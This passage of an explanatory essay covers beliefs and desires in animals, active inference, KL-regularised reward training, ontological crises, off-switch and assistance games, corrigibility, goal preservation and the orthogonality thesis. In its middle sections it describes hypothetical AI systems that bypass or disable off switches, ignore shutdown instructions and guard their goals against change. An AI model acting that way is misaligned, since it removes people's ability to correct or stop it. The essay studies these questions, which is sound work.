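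Some behaviour may look habitual only because the experiment was poor. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that this happened in a well-known human study that tried to reduce the value of a food, and in attempts to repeat it. Experimenters can't force people to eat until they no longer want a food, and a participant who still wants a crisp has a reason to keep pressing the button. Animal researchers face a similar risk. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out that rats moved from hunger to thirst change how hard they work for sucrose solution only if they have previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats' behaviour didn't depend on what they wanted.

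### Testing the belief instead

Researchers test the belief by keeping the food the same and changing how pressing the lever affects its delivery. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, for example, food came with a probability of 0.05 in each second, whether or not the rat pressed. A rat that presses because it believes pressing brings food should then press less, even if it likes the food as much as before.

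Rats usually respond to such changes. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, researchers weakened the link between one of two actions and its food, and the rats performed that action less. Some rats, given a drug that silenced a pathway between the thalamus and the cortex, adjusted as well as the others while food was arriving, but in a later test without food they no longer favoured the action that still worked. Apparently they could respond to the change as it happened but could not later use what they had learned.

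People also adjust when the effect of an action changes, even after a lot of practice. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. Participants who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as those with less training.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a behaviour that fails this kind of test. A pigeon learns that a small visual signal comes before food, and it starts pecking at the signal. The experimenters then cancel the food whenever the pigeon pecks. Eventually the signal no longer predicts food, and the pigeon stops pecking. Food then follows the signal again, and the pecking resumes. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food when it held back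 should have discouraged it from pecking, but it made the bird start again. In ordinary conditions, where pecking doesn't cancel the food, the bird would look as if it were acting on a belief and a desire.

Heyes and Dickinson explain an action by belief and desire only when there is evidence that it depends on both a belief about its effects and a desire for them. Allen and Bekoff object that no single experiment can settle whether an action depends on both. Heyes and Dickinson agree, but reply that an appeal to belief and desire explains nothing unless some results would count against it.

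### Goals written as probabilities

Some designs write the goal as a probability distribution. In active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, an agent has a generative model that assigns probabilities to what it might observe. As *Scaling active inference* (2019) explains, the same model also encodes the agent's goals as "prior preferences", which give favourable observations a high probability. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which one common version defines as

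G = KL(predicted observations ‖ preferred observations) + ambiguity

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. For a prediction *q* and a preference *p*, it is Σₒ *q*(*o*) ln(*q*(*o*)/*p*(*o*)). Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about an observation if the agent knew the true state of the world.

Suppose an animal in a dark room has preferences that give food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. If it stays, it is certain to find no food, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. If it goes outside, it expects food with probability 0.8, so the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If neither option involves ambiguity, the animal goes outside.

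These preferences don't work exactly like utilities. If food were certain outside, the divergence would be ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, so the animal would prefer the 80 per cent chance. This is because expected free energy is also lower for options that provide information, and a result the animal already knows provides none.

*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preferences about an observation as if it preferred whatever it predicts. The divergence between predicted and preferred observations is then zero both inside and outside the room, so the animal has no reason to leave.

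### Does active inference abolish desire?

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that explaining behaviour requires clearly distinguishing states that track what is probable from states that track what is valuable. They object to theories that explain everything the brain does as reducing the gap between expectation and reality. Some supporters of these theories accept that a single kind of state plays both roles, and see this as an advantage.

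A standard objection to such views, the dark room problem, is that an animal that only wanted to avoid surprises could stay in a quiet, dark room. Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* argues that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) develops the reply that the brain prioritizes some predictions over others, and that the prioritized predictions can motivate action as desires do.

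*Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* is more conciliatory. It argues that the theory's decision models contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, and illustrates this with simulated agents that leave a dark room for different reasons.

The disagreement arises partly because the theory has two versions. In one, a hungry animal in effect predicts that it will eat and then acts to make the prediction true. A single state would then both represent the future and move the animal to act, a real departure from the usual picture. This version has to explain why the animal keeps predicting that it will eat even after hours without food.

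The version that uses expected free energy keeps one distribution for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that researchers write both as P, although the two usually differ and the preferences usually stay constant while the agent runs. Hours without food would lower the animal's estimate of its chance of eating but not its preference for eating. The preference therefore has a desire's direction of fit, and this version seems to keep desire under another name.

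*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes some exceptions, which learn their preferences from experience. Such an agent could come to prefer whatever it had often observed, so evidence about what usually happens would change its goals as well as its predictions.

A related approach, control as inference, instead represents the goal through a variable for whether the agent is acting optimally. The probability of "yes" rises with the reward *r*, in proportion to exp(*r*). The agent then works out which actions are likely, assuming that the answer is yes. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* explains that designers can convert these rewards into the prior preferences of active inference. The same goal can therefore appear in a model as a prior or through the optimality variable, so calling something a "prior" does not show that it works like a belief.

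### Reward training that stays close to a base model

Developers use similar mathematics when they train language models with rewards. They start from a base model π₀, which has learned to predict text, and train a new model π to earn reward without moving too far from it:

maximise E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is an output, E[*r*(*x*)] is the average reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. The best possible π is

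π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rearranges the quantity to be maximised into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the second answer earns β ln 4 more reward. The exponential multiplies the second answer's weight by 4 relative to the first, so both weights are 0.8, and after rescaling each answer has a probability of 0.5. The difference in reward needed for this is about 1.39 when β = 1 and 0.139 when β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the model picks the output with the highest reward, but as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes, it can choose only among outputs to which the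 base model gave some probability.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends this reading to rewards from automatic correctness checks, and calls the result a generalised Bayesian update. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control and reinforcement learning by Kappen, Todorov and Ziebart between 2005 and 2010, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

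Calling reward "evidence" can mislead, because rewarding an answer makes it more probable whether or not it is true. The prior assigns probabilities to outputs, so it isn't straightforwardly a set of beliefs about the world. A base model may give a common falsehood a high probability because people often write it.

The formula has one factor for the base model and one for the reward, but the trained model does not have to store them separately. Training changes a single set of weights, and different pairs of factors could have produced the same result. A model that gives two answers equal probability might have started with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and received the rewards in the example, or started with 0.5 and 0.5 and received equal rewards. For the same reason, we could not tell Mia from Omar by their choices.

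Developers who kept the base model and know β can do better. If training reached the optimum, then for any two outputs *x* and *y*

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) = β [ln(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) − ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*))]

This recovers the differences in reward that the developers used, but only experiments on the trained model can show whether it represents that reward or pursues it as a goal.

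## What happens to an agent's values when it learns more?

When someone learns something and then starts to pursue something different, any of four things could have happened, though people often just say that the person's values have changed.

- **A new means to an old end.** Nora learns that her café is closed on Mondays, so on Mondays she goes to another one.
- **A new description of the same end.** Tom gives money to protect the fish in a bay, and he has always counted the dolphins as fish. A biologist tells him that dolphins are mammals. He still cares about the same animals but has to describe them differently.
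- **A discovery about what the end is.** Helen wants to carry out a dead friend's wishes, whatever they were. She assumes he wanted his brother to have his house, then finds a letter leaving it to a neighbour.
- **A new end.** In an example from Bostrom, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, and comes to value the child for its own sake.

We can tell these changes apart by asking what would reverse each one and what the person would accept instead. Nora would go back to her old café if it opened on Mondays, and she would skip both cafés if a friend brought her coffee. Helen would change her mind if the letter turned out to be a forgery, but she would not accept a substitute, because giving the neighbour the house is itself what her friend wanted, not a means to it. Tom will make the same everyday choices as before and act differently only where the two descriptions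 disagree, for example if a charity for fish refuses to help dolphins. The parent's change is the hardest to reverse with facts, since a parent who learned that family life would never bring the pleasures they had hoped for would usually go on loving the child.

A theorist could still say that the parent had wanted a loving relationship all along and merely found a means to it. Economists and decision theorists often reason this way. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice treat a rational agent's fundamental preferences as fixed. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares a model in which only new information changes preferences with others in which prior beliefs or fundamental desires can also change. We can test the theorist's suggestion about the parent by asking whether the supposed deeper goal guides other choices. If a loving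 relationship were the real goal, the parent should be willing to exchange the child for a slightly better relationship with someone else.

### When a new theory leaves out what the agent wanted

Tom's problem is mild because the dolphins exist under either description. A believer who loses faith in God has a worse problem, since some of their goals may no longer make sense. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* uses this loss of faith as its human example. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and an ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces an ontology that its goals depend on.

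De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an artificial agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms at all, and its utility function has nothing to apply to. (Some critics of the orthogonality thesis base an objection on such cases.)

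Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because people want the agent to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

He instead translates the utility function from the old model into the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix T*ˣ* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one the subscript 1. The method has three steps:

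1. Look for a map φ that matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old model, with probabilities. Look also for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse.
2. Choose the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model does. With D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity to minimise is

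Σₓ D(T₁*ˣ* ‖ φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the models exchanged

3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ matches it with.

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in the terms for observations. This seems to be a misprint, because the matrices would not fit together.)

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle position about equally with the two old inner positions. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other position stays at 0, as most people would expect.

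Other goals translate less neatly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. By de Blanc's figures, that position would still have a utility of 1, but the middle position would now have a utility of about 0.5. In the old model, no position was half as good as another, and nobody decided that one should be in the new model.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. A more basic problem is that the method matches states that behave alike, but a distinction that matters to an agent may make no difference to its predictions. Tom can predict the dolphins' movements equally well whether or not he counts them among the animals he meant to protect.

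*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests first specifying the objects that matter, then letting the agent find whatever matches the specification in the model it learns. This avoids translating between whole models, but the specification still has to pick out the right things in a model its writers have never seen.

### Valuing events instead of complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that part of the problem comes from attaching utility to complete physical descriptions of the world. If the world consists of quarks and someone values beauty, their utility function must contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Few people could have such a procedure, and it would need rewriting whenever our theory of physics changed.

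Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, which assigns desirabilities directly to events such as "the room is warm". The theory doesn't need complete worlds, because the agent can always add detail to an event. An agent that learns about quarks has new events to consider, but it can still value warm rooms as before.

This also allows some goals that a computer could not evaluate from a complete description of the world. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checks an endless record of days for a press will never finish if there isn't one, so it can never return −10. But the agent doesn't need that output. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that it will press the button some day, so its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the credence falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about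 −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button now gives the agent 10, so it presses it.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, agrees in a review of the essay that the ontology problem is real but thinks Demski offers only a hint of a solution. She thinks a complete one would need a language for describing the events and an account of how their desirabilities change with evidence. She argues that a utility function can apply to everyday things such as people, while physics only gives a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski replies that people move between incompatible ways of describing the world and may never finish working out how to combine what they value in each.

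The proposal seems to help de Blanc's agent, which could keep valuing a warm room and learn how warmth relates to quantum states. It helps the believer less. "God is pleased with me" may still be the most desirable event the believer can imagine, but someone who is sure it can't happen gets no guidance from it. Tom would also have to decide whether "the fish are safe" is just as desirable when the dolphins are not.

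### Agents that are uncertain about their own goal

Helen knew that she didn't know what her friend wanted, and some AI researchers want to build systems that are similarly uncertain about what people want. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn what they are, mainly from what the person does. Researchers have built such systems for simple settings. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes one called AssistanceZero, which helped in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

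*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once (bypassing the off switch), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Waiting is worth 3 more than acting at once because it avoids a 50% chance of losing 6.

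The robot wants what is best for the person, and it treats the person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that the action is bad. It therefore doesn't need a separate desire to obey. Lightning that cut the power would provide no such evidence, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

As the robot grows more certain that the action is good, it gains less from waiting:

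| Credence that the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Wait for the person | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the person never makes a mistake, a robot that is certain gains and loses nothing by waiting for their decision. If the person decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.2 when the robot's credence is 0.5, which is better than acting. When its credence is 0.9, waiting is worth 8.04, which is less than acting, so the robot acts without permission. At 0.99, it waits only if the person is wrong fewer than about six times in a thousand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than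 the evidence warrants, because that would make it less useful.

Their result also depends on the person knowing at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with information the person lacks will sometimes avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate can make the robot defer less.

### What happens when the uncertainty runs out

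Yudkowsky objects to this approach in *Fully updated deference* (LessWrong), arguing that a capable AI would not stay uncertain about its goal. It could study people until it had learned all it could about that goal, and then it would have no more reason to defer to them than an AI with a fixed goal would. If it had learned the wrong goal, people could not stop it.

The AI might also foresee this and resist being switched off in the meantime. In the example where the person is wrong one time in ten and the robot's credence is 0.5, waiting for the person is worth 4.2. If the robot could instead disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and act only if it is, that would be worth 5 − 0.3 = 4.7, assuming that finding out reduces the value by 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could have this effect.

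Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that is wrongly certain people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks them their favourite colour, kills them, and makes red paperclips.

If designers made the AI believe that it could never learn its goal from people, it would have no reason to let them decide. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cannot resolve its uncertainty about its goal will average over the possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

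Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied in the same blog post that the AI in the example could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. An AI that began with a broader range of possible goals would act cautiously and ask permission. It would ask even about doing nothing and continuing to observe, unless it was sure this was harmless, because people might object if observing used scarce resources, for example. Russell added that if the AI ended up with a goal 0.1 per cent worse than the right one, people would probably still be far better off than without its help.

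Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more information is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would leave the AI with goals far from human ones. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but it would not make a faulty AI easier to stop.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the designers' starting assumptions might exclude what people actually want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a small coding error can be enough to do this. In one of his games, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to people, with equal odds, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, which makes it calculate the −50 as +54. That robot remains properly uncertain about which case it is in, but it calculates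 that the action is better than the alternative in both, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. People therefore lose 50 in one case out of twenty, and their average result is negative whatever instructions they give.

Carey's game is a toy model, but it supports Yudkowsky's point that uncertainty about goals protects people only from mistakes the system considers possible. This matters because people want an off switch largely in case they have made a mistake in building the system. Russell may be right that careful designers can include the true goal among those the system considers possible. If they can't be sure that they have, they need the switch to work for some reason other than the system's uncertainty.

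In the off-switch game, deference is only an instrumental value, so it disappears when the belief behind it changes. Some researchers would therefore have the system value deference for its own sake. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that no amount of success at a task should outweigh obeying a shutdown instruction. In Carey's game, forcing the robot to obey raises people's average result to 0.9, but a faulty robot will still bypass the off switch if it can reach its goal that way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to prevent this by giving the system a separate value for keeping the switch within reach. It also proves that allowing correction and being beneficial are logically independent, so a system could let people switch it off and still do harm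 until they did.

### Is serving someone's preferences a terminal value?

A robot in an assistance game may try to make coffee one day and tea the next, as it learns what its owner likes. Its goal is to satisfy the owner's preferences, and that stays fixed as it learns, even though its changing behavior can suggest otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues, summarizing the approach, describe this goal as the robot's only objective, which makes it a terminal value.

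*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar observation as a criticism. The robot is uncertain which utility function a person has, but it assumes that the person has one. If some human values can't be compared with one another, no such function exists, and no evidence will lead the robot to stop looking for it.

Making coffee isn't exactly an instrumental value either. It doesn't cause the owner's wish to be satisfied the way penicillin causes a recovery, because the coffee is what the owner wanted. One could say that the robot values coffee in situations where the owner wants it. Its utility is then state-dependent, so, as with Mia and Omar, we can't separate its beliefs about the owner from its values by looking at its choices alone. The designers can tell the two apart only because they wrote the program.

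It also matters which of the owner's preferences the goal refers to. If the robot wants to satisfy whatever preferences its owner has at any given time, it has a reason to make the owner want things that are easy to provide. If it wants to satisfy only the preferences the owner has now, it has no such reason, but it will also ignore any later change of mind.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes two ways to model a system that learns its values. The system could assign probabilities to different possible values and update them, in which case it is learning about an end it already had. Or it could be a series of agents, each of which uses new information to choose the next one's values, in which case new ends replace old ones. One way to tell which model fits is to ask whether the earlier agent would welcome the change. Helen was glad to find the letter because it helped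 her do what she already wanted. An agent that had never wanted the evidence to decide its goals would not have that reason to welcome a change in them.

### Why agents protect their final goals

In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows he would kill them if he took the pill, so he refuses. He would be content with killing after taking the pill, but he decides based on the values he has before taking it.

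An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this general tendency "goal-content integrity". The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will often revise as it learns. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goals could matter more than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy is deleted, provided the others have the same goals.

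The argument also applies to an agent that is uncertain about its goal. Such an agent may welcome new evidence about what people want and still resist their attempts to change how it learns from that evidence. It would judge the change by its present learning rule and conclude that a different rule would lead it to the wrong goal.

Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting its partners check that it does. Others may also reward or punish it for having certain goals, as in Häggström's case of the paperclip maximiser that accepts a new goal in return for more paperclips. Some agents have final goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. An agent may also delete a goal if the memory needed to store it is worth more than the goal. If part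 of a utility function would make a difference of 1,000 but has only a one-in-a-million chance of being needed, keeping it has an expected value of 0.001.

People seem much less protective of their values. Bostrom suggests that this is often because we don't know exactly what our values are, and want our beliefs about them to improve. If so, many apparent changes of value would be more like Helen's discovery. The decision to have a child is harder to explain, since the person can predict that they will come to value something they don't particularly value now. Perhaps an existing value gives them a reason to acquire the new one. They may already want to be someone who loves a child, or they may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept the new value as part of it.

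The argument predicts only what an agent will try to do if it foresees a change and can prevent it. It doesn't show that goals stay the same. Gandhi could still have taken the pill by accident, and a system that developers are retraining may be unable to stop them.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If people are often wrong about how to get what they want, an AI that did exactly as they asked might not help them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but leave him disappointed. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

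Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this for humanity as a whole, by working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the former and not intervene in the latter. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. The article describes the proposal as much too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI.

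The plan aims to correct people's beliefs while keeping their values, but it doesn't keep every desire. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and would be horrified by his wish if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave that wish out of Fred's volition. He suggests that if people could routinely change their own minds this way, we would see Fred's regret about Steve as very similar to his regret about the box.

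The two cases differ because a fact about the diamond shows that Fred chose the wrong box, but there may be no fact about Steve that shows Fred's hatred is mistaken. The AI drops the hatred because it conflicts with something else Fred wants, so the AI has to know which of his desires he would side with. Even with the boxes, it has to know that Fred wants the diamond and merely believes that it is in box A. If Wei Dai is right that the same preferences can be divided into beliefs and values in different ways, the AI can't learn this from Fred's choices alone.

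The difficulty is greater for someone like Daniel, who thinks it is wrong to put some people out of work so that others can earn more. Arbital's account would let the AI consider how he would respond to more facts and arguments. If his view rests on a false belief about what happens to people who lose their jobs, correcting that belief could show the AI what he really wants. But if the view is one of his values and a long enough series of arguments would replace it, the AI could support a policy that Daniel opposes and count that as helping him.

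## Do beliefs improve with intelligence while values stay fixed?

If a long enough series of arguments could replace one of Daniel's values, more thinking can change what people want as well as what they believe. Many readers of the orthogonality thesis have a simpler view, in which an agent's beliefs get closer to the truth as it becomes more intelligent, but its values stay the same. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* cites published versions of this view, including a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that calls an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary".

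A good argument supports part of this view. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we can score predictions objectively. Suppose a machine is 80 per cent sure that the sky will be blue. If its reward is the probability it gave to whatever happens, it does best to exaggerate. Claiming 100 per cent earns 0.8 on average, while honestly reporting 80 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for not blue earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, honesty does best. Reporting 80 per cent earns about −0.50 on average, and reporting 99 per cent earns about −0.93.

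According to the supplement, two good predictors with the same information should therefore come to agree, but skill at planning does not push two planners towards the same goal. Generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, can be equally skilled.

That slogan compares different agents and doesn't imply that any one agent keeps the goals it started with. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, published in 2024, relies on this distinction. Taylor calls a part of a mind "orthogonal" if it is basically independent of intelligence, "diagonal" if it approaches a single point as intelligence grows, and "oblique" if it does neither.

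| View of values | Do an agent's values change as it gets smarter? | Do different agents end up with the same values? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | no | no |
| Diagonal | yes | yes |
| Oblique | yes | no |

Taylor claims that agents don't tend to divide into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that improve with it. Taylor mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. But Taylor thinks some of the arguments also cast doubt on the weak form.

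### Becoming more consistent

Nobody can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, and Taylor argues that less intelligent agents fall further short of the ideal. Consider someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. No utility function fits these preferences, because tea would need a higher utility than itself. A trader could charge this person a penny for each swap to a preferred drink and repeat the cycle indefinitely. A more intelligent agent would notice the losses and become more consistent. Taylor concludes that high intelligence is hard to combine with inconsistent preferences, and low intelligence with consistent ones, which would make the strong form false.

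The drinker can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing tea over coffee makes coffee the favourite, reversing coffee over juice makes it juice, and reversing juice over tea makes it tea. So the drinker has to want something different to become consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which preference should change, and three people with the same circle could end up with three different favourites. Taylor's description seems exactly right in this case.

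It is less clear that the argument weakens the strong form. Circular preferences aren't a goal that anyone could work out how to achieve, so the strong form doesn't cover them. A paperclip maximiser's preferences are consistent from the start, so a trader can't exploit them in this way. A beginner at chess can also want to win as single-mindedly as a grandmaster does and still play badly. The argument counts more strongly against the idea that values stay fixed, at least for agents that start out inconsistent, as people do.

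### Credences that never meet

Taylor's next argument uses a model of how a limited reasoner could handle mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), which Taylor co-wrote, describes a program whose credences work like market prices. Traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if the program's theorem-prover proves the statement. The program counts as a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents after the theorem-prover proved it, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each, so the price has to rise.

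Similar reasoning shows that each credence eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit for ever by buying low and selling high. The credence settles at 1 for statements the axioms prove and at 0 for statements they refute. For statements the axioms neither prove nor refute, it settles strictly between 0 and 1, and two inductors can settle on different numbers. Reasoners' beliefs about such statements therefore needn't converge, however long they think.

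These credences don't behave like fixed values either, because they shift as the inductor makes them consistent with one another. Taylor suggests that a designer could represent utility with a symbol in the inductor's mathematical language. The program's judgements about what is worth having would then shift in the same way, but such programs would not all come to agree.

The disagreement between inductors would affect only an agent that cares whether something *ever* happens, like Demski's agent with the button. For example, if a computer program will run forever but the axioms can't prove it, two inductors may always disagree about whether it will eventually stop. But for any given number of steps, they can check that the program hasn't stopped by then, so their predictions about what anyone will observe by a given date still converge.

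Designers can also control more than Taylor's argument suggests. A later mathematical result shows that, for any finite list of undecidable statements, there is an inductor whose final credences come as close as you like to any consistent set of numbers chosen in advance. The proof adds a trader with a very large budget that pushes the prices back whenever they stray from those numbers. Taylor doubts that we can specify part of a mind beforehand and have it survive reflection, but this construction does roughly that. However, as Taylor notes, it is hard to know ahead of time which statements are undecidable.

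An agent also doesn't have to put its goal into the market. A paperclip maximiser could use a logical inductor only to predict how many paperclips each action would produce, so its estimates would change while its goal stayed the same. The argument therefore refutes the claim that all beliefs converge, and it describes one kind of agent whose goal changes as it reflects. The strong form requires only that some efficient agent can keep its goal, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

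### Noticing symmetries

Thinking also leads people to notice that they treat similar things differently. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip that wins £110 or loses £100, however rich they were. If extra pounds never become more valuable to them as they get richer, the value of an extra pound must fall by at least an eleventh for every £210 they gain. Once they were £21,000 richer, an extra pound would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was worth to them before. Hardly anyone values money like that, so a person who does the calculation may start accepting small bets.

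Taylor describes several cases in which reflection seems to change what people value. One is excessive caution about bets. Others concern personal identity and the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Taylor says that people who have thought more about these questions accept the surprising answers more often, and that this change is hard to describe as learning facts while values stay constant.

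Some of the cases are easier to describe as corrections of factual mistakes than Taylor allows. Money is mostly a means, so the cautious gambler may have been wrong about how much difference £100 makes. Someone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same atoms could change their mind after learning some physics. The repugnant conclusion is a better example, because it isn't obvious what factual mistake a person corrects by accepting it. But Taylor offers no survey, and the people who keep thinking about surprising conclusions may be the ones who like them.

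The argument also assumes that an agent dislikes arbitrary distinctions. Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday indifference could correctly believe that he singles out one day of the week for no reason, but he will change only if he also minds being arbitrary. If a highly intelligent mind needed special machinery to stop itself from minding arbitrariness, the strong form would be false for goals like his. Taylor's examples all come from humans, most of whom do mind it, so we can't infer from them whether other minds would need that machinery.

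Taylor has further reasons for doubting the division. One is the ontological crisis, in which an agent's new theory leaves out what it wanted. Another is the exchange between probability and utility that turned Mia into Omar. A third concerns engineering. If designers build one part of an AI to predict and another to hold its goal, the predicting part may search through so many programs that it finds and runs one with a goal of its own. AI safety researchers have called such a program an optimisation daemon. This danger counts against simple ways of separating beliefs from values, but Taylor accepts that someone may find a better design that avoids it.

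### Does competition favour goals that feed intelligence?

Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, it might lose to its rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake have an advantage. A paperclip maximiser has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject any improvement that would weaken its commitment to making paperclips. An agent that wants to be more capable has neither problem. The essay doesn't predict that such an agent would be kind to people.

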